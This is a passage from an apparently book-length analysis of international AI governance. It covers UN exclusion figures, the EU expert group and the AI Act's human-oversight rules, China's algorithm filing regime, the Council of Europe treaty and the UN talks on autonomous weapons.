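African and Latin American governments were also developing AI policy. Mauritius published an AI strategy in 2018, Egypt in 2021 and Rwanda in 2023. The African Union had a working group on AI by 2020 but did not adopt a continental strategy until 2024. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), Latin American and Caribbean ministers meeting in Santiago, Chile, in October 2023 issued a declaration that expressly aligned the region with UNESCO's principles. They also set up a working group to prepare a regional council on AI. Natorski reports that seventeen states are involved in that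 work, but that Argentina, Costa Rica and many Caribbean countries, which attended the first meeting, are not. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, developing countries were among those pressing hardest for a treaty.

The most quoted measure of exclusion comes from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in October 2023 with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), checked which states had joined seven initiatives: the OECD and G20 principles, declarations by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, and the declarations from the first two AI summits, at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

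The first of these numbers means less than it seems to, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement and no country outside the G7 could have belonged to all seven. The figure of 118, about three-fifths of the UN's members, is more informative, but it also depends on the choice of initiatives. The Advisory Body left out regional projects and the UN's own work. If it had counted UNESCO's Recommendation, the number of states that belonged to none would have fallen close to zero.

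### Legitimacy and the case for small groups

Many critics think this exclusion made the resulting rules illegitimate. The governments of Kenya and Peru had no say in the OECD's principles, though people in Nairobi and Lima use the same chatbots and hiring software as people in Paris. Global Partners Digital argued that only forums open to every state can give rules this legitimacy. Exclusion can matter even when a text isn't binding, because the OECD's definition of AI later passed into law, and states that join an initiative late usually have to accept wording that others have settled.

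A further objection is that rich countries write rules that don't suit poorer ones. UNESCO's Recommendation, which more states took part in drafting, provides some evidence for this. It covers local languages, standards for exported systems, the right to development and the cost of attending meetings, all of which the OECD's principles treat briefly or not at all. This difference in priorities does not show that the OECD's principles harmed any developing country, and Brazil, Egypt and Peru adopted them voluntarily.

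Defenders of small groups reply that a body with 193 members can agree only on something weak. They can point to the UNESCO talks, where a week of negotiation barely changed the draft, two states objected repeatedly, and the most important sentence contained undefined terms. Small groups can also include the states that matter most for a technology. An official who took part in the OECD's work told Natorski that the chair had steered the work towards a text the United States could accept, and the United States did adhere to it. The United States never had to take a position on UNESCO's text in 2021.

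However, this argument fails as a claim about principles. UNESCO took two years, compared with the OECD's one, and produced a longer and often more precise document. China also accepted UNESCO's document but did not join the OECD Recommendation. Small membership did not guarantee an effective institution either. According to Natorski, the dominance of France and Canada, uncertain funding and an unclear mandate strained the Global Partnership on AI.

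The argument is stronger for treaties. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, points out that the first negotiations on a binding international AI treaty took place at the Council of Europe, a regional body that lets non-member states join its conventions. Its 46 members drafted the text with the EU, observers such as the United States and Japan, and six other states, including Argentina, Peru and Uruguay. No African government was among them. African states may now ask to join the convention, but they had no part in negotiating its terms.

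## Europe's move from ethics guidelines to binding law

The EU can pass laws that bind companies directly, a power that UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe lack, but it began with voluntary guidance. In April 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published an AI strategy that aimed to increase investment, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. Ethics guidelines followed in April 2019, and a White Paper with options for regulation followed in February 2020. In April 2021 the Commission proposed a law, the AI Act.

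### The expert group and its guidelines

In June 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, with 52 members from companies, universities, trade unions, and consumer and human-rights organisations. It asked the group for ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and for separate policy and investment recommendations for governments. Smuha, the group's coordinator, recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the members had six months to produce a first draft and three more to revise it. The draft came out on 18 December 2018 and drew more than 500 comments.

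Some of the comments changed the text considerably. The draft had promoted trustworthy AI "made in Europe", but commenters wanted the guidelines to cover all AI used in Europe, wherever it was made. Others complained that the draft blurred ethics and law, so that companies might treat voluntary principles as a substitute for legal duties. A small legal task force revised the document to remove that impression. In the final version, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and the guidelines are not meant to replace regulation or discourage it.

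The guidelines set seven requirements, covering human oversight, technical safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, fairness, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. Most of these were already familiar from other principles documents. The new part was a list of questions for checking a particular system against each requirement. Andrea Renda, a member of the group, considered this the main advance, writing in *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that principles would be "put to the test" for the first time. A trial of the list ran from June to December 2019 and included 50 day-long interviews with companies, according to *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021). The group published the revised checklist in July 2020. It is a self-assessment, and a company that finds serious problems does not have to report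 them.

### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, attacked the guidelines in a newspaper article the week they appeared. According to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject.

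Metzinger's main complaint was about "red lines", or uses of AI that should be prohibited whatever their benefits. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting them. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that industry members then pushed to delete the term throughout the document. The final text instead lists several of these subjects as "critical concerns".

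Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave a similar account, saying that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl was responsible for the term's removal. Bonefeld-Dahl heads DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft. She declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, but defended the group's work as balanced in a WIRED article that the Michael Dukakis Institute republished as *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*. Microsoft had openly welcomed the choice of "concerns" over "red lines" in its comment on the draft. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies, and trade associations brought industry's share to half.

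Smuha, the coordinator, replied that the group worked by consensus, so no camp could impose its views. Any member could have refused to sign and attached a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. She also thought it unfair to blame the group for producing non-binding guidelines, since the Commission had asked for them.

The consensus rule only partly answers Metzinger's complaint, because although it prevented companies from adding text that others rejected, it also helped them block text that others wanted, which is what he says happened. The group's rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but supporters of red lines could hardly count on winning one when industry held half the seats. The guidelines did keep one strong provision, that a system should not go ahead in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, but they leave that judgement to the people building or using the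 system.

Pressure to delete material came from academics as well as industry. An early draft had a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that escape human control. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if it stayed. Only a footnote recording the disagreement survives. Smuha recalls that members argued about the subject until the last hour of their last meeting, and that they did not divide into industry and its critics.

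Metzinger also accused companies of "ethics washing", meaning that they use ethical debate to delay or prevent legislation. Molavi Vasse'i (2019) argued in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that the Commission should have relied on human-rights law from the start, because it is already binding and has methods for settling conflicts between rights. The expert group had suspended its discussion of regulation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, but returned to it seven months later, in June 2019. With the same industry members, it recommended that the EU consider binding rules for the "critical concerns" and suggested compulsory record-keeping, audits and advance checks for AI that could significantly affect people's lives.

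### The White Paper and the proposed AI Act

Ursula von der Leyen, who became president of the Commission in December 2019, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. In that time, the Commission instead published the White Paper of 19 February 2020, which set out possible legal requirements for high-risk AI. The Commission describes the paper as "largely inspired" by the expert group's work. But two of the group's ethicists, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

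A public consultation drew more than 1,215 contributions, and most respondents supported regulation, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the AI Act. In October 2020 the European Parliament sent the Commission its own draft law on AI ethics. The Commission's proposal, published on 21 April 2021, sorted AI systems by how risky their uses are.

| Tier | Examples in the 2021 draft | Rule |
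|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring by public authorities; subliminal manipulation that causes harm | Ban |
| High risk | Software for hiring, credit scoring, border control or the courts; safety components of products such as medical devices | Legal requirements and a check before sale |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure that AI is involved |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No new duties |

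Most of the red lines reappeared in this proposal in some form. The draft banned social scoring by public authorities and required chatbots to be identifiable as machines. It barred police from using live face recognition in public places except to find victims such as missing children, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Those exceptions are wide, but a judge or an independent authority normally had to approve each use. UNESCO's sentence against mass surveillance includes no such check. The red line on autonomous weapons did not reappear, because the draft excluded AI made only for military purposes.

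### Human oversight, from the checklist to Article 14

The human oversight requirement shows what changed when guidance became law. The 2018 strategy did not use the term, as Griesel and Matschak (2025) note in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, but it called for people to be able to retrace how a system reached a decision. The 2019 guidelines described three forms of oversight, in which a person can step in on every decision, monitor the system as it runs, or decide whether and how to use it. They allowed developers to make up for weaker oversight with more testing.

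The White Paper was more concrete about human oversight. For example, a bank's software might reject a credit card application on its own, provided a person could review the rejection afterwards. Article 14 of the proposed AI Act required providers to design high-risk systems so that people could effectively oversee them. Those people had to be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it.

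| | Guidelines (2019) | Proposal (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Nobody, though the text invites everyone who builds or uses AI professionally to do so | The provider, usually the company that develops the system; its customers must follow the instructions |
| Proof required | None; answers to the checklist can stay private | Technical documentation, a signed declaration of conformity and, for most listed uses, an entry in a public database |
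| Who inspects | Nobody | National authorities, with access to documents and data |
| Maximum fine | None | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

Under the ethics guidelines, a company with a turnover of €2 billion that sold software for scoring loan applicants could ignore human oversight without consequence. Under the proposed law, it would have to give a bank's loan officers a way to question and overrule a score, document how this worked, and declare that the product complied. The bank's supervisory authority could ask for the evidence, and a breach could cost the company up to €80 million. The highest fines, €30 million or 6% of turnover, were mainly for banned practices.

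The change was smaller in other respects. Most providers of high-risk software would still check their own products before sale, although a false declaration would now have legal consequences. The proposal also left the meaning of "effectively" to technical standards and, ultimately, the courts. Griesel and Matschak question how a company could meet such demanding requirements in a product meant to save money by deciding automatically. A bank might formally comply even if its loan officers approved every score in seconds.

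On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, then, obligation and delegation rose sharply, while precision rose less.

Stix, who coordinated the expert group for a time, says the seven requirements formed the basis of the legal duties for high-risk systems. This is true of most of them, since the proposed duties cover data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. But environmental well-being was left to voluntary codes of conduct, and fairness was mostly reduced to a duty to examine data for bias. The proposal also gave people affected by these systems, such as rejected loan applicants, no right to complain or to receive an explanation. Lawmakers added both rights to the final Act.

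### General-purpose models

The 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because it assigned duties according to a system's intended purpose. A language model can write a poem, translate a contract or rank job applicants, and its developer need not have any of these uses in mind. If a small firm adapted such a model to score loan applicants, the firm would have a provider's legal duties, even though only the model's developer knew how it had been trained.

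The Council of the EU, which represents member governments, began to address general-purpose AI before ChatGPT drew wide attention to it. The Council's position, agreed in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and left the details for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed direct duties for developers of "foundation models", including assessing risks and providing a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

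In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected that binding rules for the models themselves would hold back European developers, and proposed codes of conduct instead. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023), an opinion article published by Social Europe that month, blamed private lobbying by large technology companies for the attempt to leave advanced AI unregulated. Lobbying was heavy, but the three governments also had their own industrial reasons, since France and Germany both had start-ups building such models.

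The December 2023 deal created two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of them must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about thirty times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

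The AI Act, which took its definition of AI from the OECD, entered into force in August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine the developers of those models since August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to apply that month too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late. Lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. As a result, Article 14 still does not bind a company that sells loan software, more than seven years after the guidelines were published.

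### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe took a separate route to binding rules. On 17 May 2019 its members' foreign ministers agreed to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). That September they set up a committee to study the question. In their 2020 report to that committee, Ienca and Vayena advised against relying on soft law in place of mandatory rules. They saw a particular risk that companies with a conflict of interest would promote self-regulation to avoid legislation.

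A second committee negotiated the treaty from 2022. The Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May 2024, exactly five years after the ministers' decision, and opened it for signature in September. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life, and must give people ways to challenge harmful decisions. Governments report to a conference of the parties. The treaty sets no fines and creates no court or inspectorate.

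The treaty has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It also mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet in use. Parties must apply the treaty to their government agencies and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, they can either apply its obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures", so two parties could treat a private bank's loan software very differently.

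The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign, but by March 2026 no signatory had ratified it.

### Why the EU could legislate

Unlike a treaty, an EU regulation binds even the member states that voted against it. Most EU laws need a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments (at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population), so one government cannot block them alone.

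The Commission based the AI Act mainly on the EU's treaty power to harmonise national laws for the single market. The *Explanatory Memorandum* warns that some member states were already considering their own rules. Without a common law, a company that sold hiring software across the EU might have had to meet up to 27 different sets of requirements. The prospect of a single set gave businesses a reason to accept EU regulation that they would not have had in an organisation such as UNESCO.

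Data protection law provided a model for the AI Act proposal. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, and national authorities enforce it with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The proposal copied that reach and set the same maximum fine for neglecting human oversight. The regulation had also shown that European rules could spread abroad. Smuha points out that several countries had adopted similar laws, and by 2019 the Commission had judged data protection in 13 countries and territories adequate for receiving Europeans' data.

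The EU already had most of these advantages in April 2018, when the Commission chose guidelines, so they explain why it could legislate but not why it decided to. It decided to legislate because of political pressure over the next two years from the expert group's second report, von der Leyen's promise, and calls from the Parliament and national leaders.

Basing the Act on the single market also had the drawback of limiting national regulation. The proposal's opening recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021), states that the regulation would prevent member states from imposing their own restrictions on AI unless it explicitly allowed them. A government that wanted stricter rules for loan software than the Act contained might therefore have had to persuade the rest of the EU first.

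## China's AI principles, rules and international positions, 2017–2023

China's first binding rules on AI algorithms took effect in March 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. China, too, had begun with a strategy and voluntary principles. A committee under its science ministry wrote the official principles, but its internet regulator, whose main concern was what people read and watched online, led the work on the rules.

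### The 2017 plan

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It sets targets for three dates, each combining industrial goals with a step towards ethical norms and law. The targets below come from the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a group that translates Chinese technology policy.

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Ethics and law |
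|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | First system of laws and norms; ability to assess and control AI's security |
| 2030 | China is the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and norms |

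The industrial targets turned out to be modest. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that China's core AI industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. That is three times the 2025 target and above the 2030 target, although officials may have changed what they count as core industry.

The government also kept roughly to its legal timetable, but its rules covered different subjects from those it had planned. The plan listed self-driving cars and service robots as fields that urgently needed safety laws, whereas the rules that made China a pioneer dealt with news feeds and video apps. The planners also expected the government to use AI to help maintain social stability, because they believed it could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner".

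### Three sets of principles

| | Beijing AI Principles | Governance Principles | Ethical Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 25 May 2019 | 17 June 2019 | 25 September 2021 |
| Issuer | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute | Expert committee under the science ministry | The same committee |
| Content | 15 principles | 8 principles | 6 basic and 18 specific requirements |
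| Future AI | Research the risks of superintelligence | Research the risks of "increasingly advanced AI" | Keep AI "always under human control" |
| Penalties | None | None | None |

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Peking University, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed them, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles*. Zeng also sat on the government's expert committee, whose seven members included people from the online retailer JD.com and the face-recognition company Megvii. The science ministry had set up the committee in March 2019 to research policy and look for areas of international cooperation, according to New America's *Translation* (2019).

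Much of the content would have been familiar to European policymakers. All three documents call for fairness, privacy and accountability, and the two from 2019 also call for transparency. The Beijing principles are closer to the Asilomar principles than to most official texts because they call for avoiding a "malicious AI race" and studying the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The EU's expert group had reduced its section on long-term risks to a footnote just weeks earlier.

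The differences are mostly in three ideas. The first of the committee's eight principles is "harmony and friendliness", which covers human well-being, harmony between people and machines, and the security of society. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) traces this emphasis to Confucian thought and contrasts it with a European tradition of protecting individuals from harm. A more recent source is "harmonious society", a Communist Party slogan since the mid-2000s.

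Shared development covers regions and industries as well as people. The committee wanted AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor regions, modernise every industry and avoid monopolies over data. EU guidelines on fairness focus more on groups such as women, ethnic minorities and disabled people, although the Chinese principles also oppose bias and discrimination.

Japan had also included controllability on its list for the G7 in 2016. In the Chinese texts, controllability includes a person's right to stop using an AI system at any time, but the committee paired it with a Chinese word that can mean either "safe" or "secure". A call for "safe and controllable" AI can therefore refer to a robot that shuts down when switched off or to a technology that does not threaten the state.

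Privacy can mean very different things in different sets of AI principles. Fung and Etienne explain that Chinese privacy principles restrain companies and criminals while the state keeps full access to personal data. The EU guidelines they examined were voluntary, like the Chinese principles, which weakens the contrast they draw between European rules about what AI "must" do and Chinese aims for gradual improvement.

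### The first binding rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), led the drafting of three sets of rules. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, attributes the first set to the Party's alarm at Toutiao, a news app. The app chose stories for each reader, which weakened the Party's power to decide what everyone saw.

The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, cover feeds, search results, rankings and software that assigns work. Companies must promote "positive energy" and let staff intervene in lists of popular topics, so that prominent items fit "mainstream value orientations". The rules also give users the right to switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and to get an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests.

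Some provisions came from outside the Party. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps endangered riders by setting their routes and delivery times. It caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had drafted protections for workers scheduled by algorithms, including rules on their pay and rest. The final version, however, dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2022).

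The second set of rules took effect on 10 January 2023 and covers "deep synthesis", meaning the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Face-swapping videos prompted the rules, and Sheehan reports that technology companies persuaded officials to avoid the more sinister word "deepfakes". AGORA's text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) requires a company that offers a face-swapping app to check its users' real identities and review their inputs and the app's outputs. The company must also tell users to get consent from the person whose face they are using, and put a conspicuous label, which nobody may remove, on any result that might mislead the public.

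Officials signed those rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By April 2023 they had drafted a third set for generative AI, and the final version took effect on 15 August. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China Issues Generative AI Regulations* (2023), an analysis by an American law firm, finds that the regulators relaxed several duties in the final version. For example, the draft required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, while the final text requires them to take "effective measures" to increase it. Companies must also uphold "Core Socialist Values" and take steps to prevent discrimination by race, sex, age and other characteristics.

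### How a company files an algorithm

A company launching a short-video app with a personalized feed in mainland China must first decide whether the feed has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", that is, whether it could influence what people think or bring them together to act. The rules don't define either phrase, but a popular video feed would almost certainly qualify.

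The company then has ten working days from the launch to file through the CAC's website. It submits its name, the algorithm's type and use, and a report assessing the algorithm's security. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the user manual and found that the form also covers every data set used in training, its source, and whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. Companies do not appear to hand over the code.

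If the papers are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display in the app with a link to the public part of the filing. If the filed information changes, the company has ten working days to update it. A company that fails to file gets a warning and a deadline to do so. If it refuses to comply, or the case is serious, officials can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000), though the suspension would hurt a video app far more than the fine.

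The public learns little from these filings. The CAC published the first 30 in August 2022, and in one of them the social network Weibo described its list of popular searches as a sum of three kinds of popularity multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du comment that an outsider could have guessed this. Officials may not learn much more, since ByteDance employees reportedly had to use metaphors to explain their algorithms to the CAC.

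The filing procedure is much tougher in practice for generative AI, although the 2023 measures only refer companies back to the 2022 filing rules. Angela Huyue Zhang describes it as a registration that many companies can complete without a licence, while Sheehan thinks officials turned it into something close to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process, and their accounts mostly support Sheehan. Many models need only the ordinary filing, but the makers of a public chatbot must usually also give officials test accounts before launch, and may have to retrain the model several times. By August 2024, 190 models had passed.

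### Principles, law and content control

The 2019 principles can look like a first draft of the 2022 rules. The committee had asked for people's "right to know and right to choose", and the rules let users switch off recommendations. It had also opposed monopolies over data, and the rules forbid companies to use algorithms for unfair competition. Fung and Etienne's 2021 claim that China's principles were "not paths to regulation" therefore seems at first to have been wrong.

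The legal texts suggest that the rules had other origins. Their opening articles cite laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, but not the principles. Sheehan's history also starts with Toutiao, face-swapping and delivery riders. There is no good evidence that the regulators worked from the principles, though these may have made some ideas familiar to officials. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China, found a large gap between the country's broad principles and its practice. Fung and Etienne correctly predicted that China would regulate particular uses of AI once they had caused trouble and would avoid a general law on AI.

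Content control explains much more, starting with which systems need a filing. A service needs one if it can sway public opinion, whether or not it is physically dangerous. A chatbot that tells jokes to the public would probably need one. But the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's translation, exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a model capable of helping with cyberattacks and have no obligations under these measures if it kept the model in-house. The insiders Bit Wise interviewed all expected the official tests to focus on content.

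The other provisions had substance too. Some had little to do with censorship, such as a delivery rider's right to rest and a ban on charging some customers unreasonably more for the same goods. Officials who can examine a chatbot before launch and hold it back over a political answer could also later use that procedure to hold one back over instructions for making a weapon. Up to 2023, though, the rules gave them far more detailed grounds for objecting to political answers than to weapons instructions.

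### Sovereignty and the UN

China argued internationally that each state had the right to govern technology in its own way. In September 2020 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed a Global Initiative on Data Security, under which governments would respect one another's control over data and refrain from mass surveillance of other states. The initiative did not cover governments' surveillance of their own populations.

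China then sent two papers to meetings of the UN convention on conventional weapons. In December 2021 it called on governments to keep military AI under human control and not to use it to pursue absolute military advantage. In November 2022 it addressed the ethical governance of AI more generally, asking for ethics reviews and an international agreement that respected each country's practices. *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, a study of the domestic debate, finds a similar preference for ethics based on sovereignty rather than universal rules. It also finds a deliberate use of ambiguity, and China's position on a weapons ban was likewise ambiguous.

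President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes risk-based testing, human control and protection against discrimination, which European officials could also have endorsed. It also asserts every country's equal right to develop AI whatever its "social system", and opposes "exclusive groups" and barriers in the AI supply chain, a year after the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips.

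The Initiative calls on companies to respect the sovereignty of the countries where they sell AI and to strictly obey local law. UNESCO's Recommendation calls on them to follow their home country's ethical standards as well. The English text of the Initiative does not use the term "human rights", which China's own committee had used in 2019.

China also backed UN talks on an international institution to govern AI, and a bigger voice for developing countries. It did not specify the institution's powers, and it wanted decisions by consensus, which would let any state block a rule. In July 2025 China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and a year later 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, placing the organization outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

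Some analysts see all this as an effort to export state control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Beijing wants the world's AI standards to mirror its authoritarian norms at home. A policy brief from the University of Lodz (2026), based on 794 documents from Chinese diplomacy at the UN in 2024 and 2025, concludes that Beijing keeps the discussion on vague, non-binding principles to avoid legal commitments and awkward questions about surveillance. The second account fits the Initiative better, because the Initiative's text would make it harder for other countries to object to censorship in China but would not require them to copy it.

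Diplomacy was also one purpose of the earlier principles. Zeng said in Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) that the Beijing text reflected a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". But China's ethics work was probably not meant only for foreigners, since the State Council had scheduled ethical norms in 2017 as part of a domestic plan, and the 2021 norms give detailed instructions to people who develop, sell and use AI in China.

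## UN talks on autonomous weapons and declarations on military AI

The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, and the Council of Europe's treaty does not cover national defence. States discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including blinding lasers. More governments asked for a binding treaty on a use of AI there than in any other worldwide forum of the period. By late 2026, after more than twelve years of talks, they had not started to negotiate one.

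The talks concern lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Suppose an army's drone circles over a battlefield for three hours and dives onto anything its software recognises as a tank. An officer orders the launch and sets the search area, but nobody approves the strike itself. Much of the disagreement is about whether that officer has enough control, and whether the law should require more.

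### From informal meetings to a General Assembly vote

In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 the treaty's five-yearly review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Any party can attend, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups can take part as observers. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a review by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin for the research institute SIPRI, explains that states deliberately kept the group's task vague because they still saw the problem very differently.

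The group agreed on ten "possible" guiding principles in 2018. A year later it removed "possible" and added an eleventh principle, on the interaction between people and machines. The parties endorsed all eleven in November 2019 but could not agree at the same meeting to begin work on a legal instrument, as LeGrone reported in *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW*.

The group then lost much of 2020 to the pandemic. Russia wanted to wait until everyone could meet in person and stayed away from the September session, which delegates could join online. The group cancelled its November session. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's review of the following year, Bruun suspects that some states, particularly Russia, used the argument over formalities to delay the talks.

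States had hoped to have recommendations ready for the next review conference, in December 2021, but the group's last session before the conference produced none of substance. In a joint statement, Switzerland (2021) and fifteen other states, among them Germany, Brazil and South Africa, said this had "disappointed us deeply". The conference gave the group only ten more days of meetings, in 2022. That March, less than two weeks after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to accept the agenda, and the experts spent the week in informal meetings, where they could not take decisions.

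Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Its disarmament committee approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023, the day the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December as resolution 78/241, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted against, and China abstained. Switzerland (2024), a lead sponsor, welcomed the "strong support". The United States voted in favour, but a yes vote committed states to little, because the resolution stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views without calling for negotiations.

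### How one state can block a mandate

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. The expert group cannot renew or change its own mandate, so the parties must agree each time on what it should do and for how many days. If they don't agree, the talks stop. A state that opposes a treaty can therefore object to a phrase until the others, who need some decision to continue the talks, offer a weaker one.

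At the August 2019 session, the experts had two days to finish a report, and the last meeting ran until 3:08 in the morning. *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (Acheson, 2019), a campaigner's account, describes how Russia insisted on changing words in every paragraph of the draft conclusions and recommendations while the other delegations followed the edits on a screen. Russia also maintained that autonomy is not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons. Many existing weapons do already have some autonomy, but accepting Russia's claim would have left the group with hardly anything to discuss.

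The United States refused to accept the phrase "human control" on its own, and it was removed, although most states wanted it and the group's earlier reports had used it. Acheson writes that France, Russia and Britain also objected to the phrase. A passage on racial and gender bias in data also disappeared, though nobody had opposed it. Ireland and South Africa asked why, and by Acheson's account they got no proper answer.

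The experts left the parties to decide at their November meeting how many days the group would meet in 2020 and 2021, and whether it could develop parts of a framework or only consider them. Almost every state wanted 30 days in total. Only Russia insisted on 20, citing the CCW's poor finances. The parties settled on 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 in 2021, which guaranteed only the 20 days Russia wanted.

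Russia also opposed adding "development" of a framework to the group's task, but the word went into the mandate anyway. States probably save their vetoes for what matters most to them, since a lone state that blocks every proposal risks driving the others to another forum.

### Two of the eleven principles

Most of the guiding principles restate existing law or make very general points, such as that humanitarian law applies to all weapons and that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. An opening sentence states that the principles are "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Two of the principles show particularly well how states with opposed aims could agree on a text.

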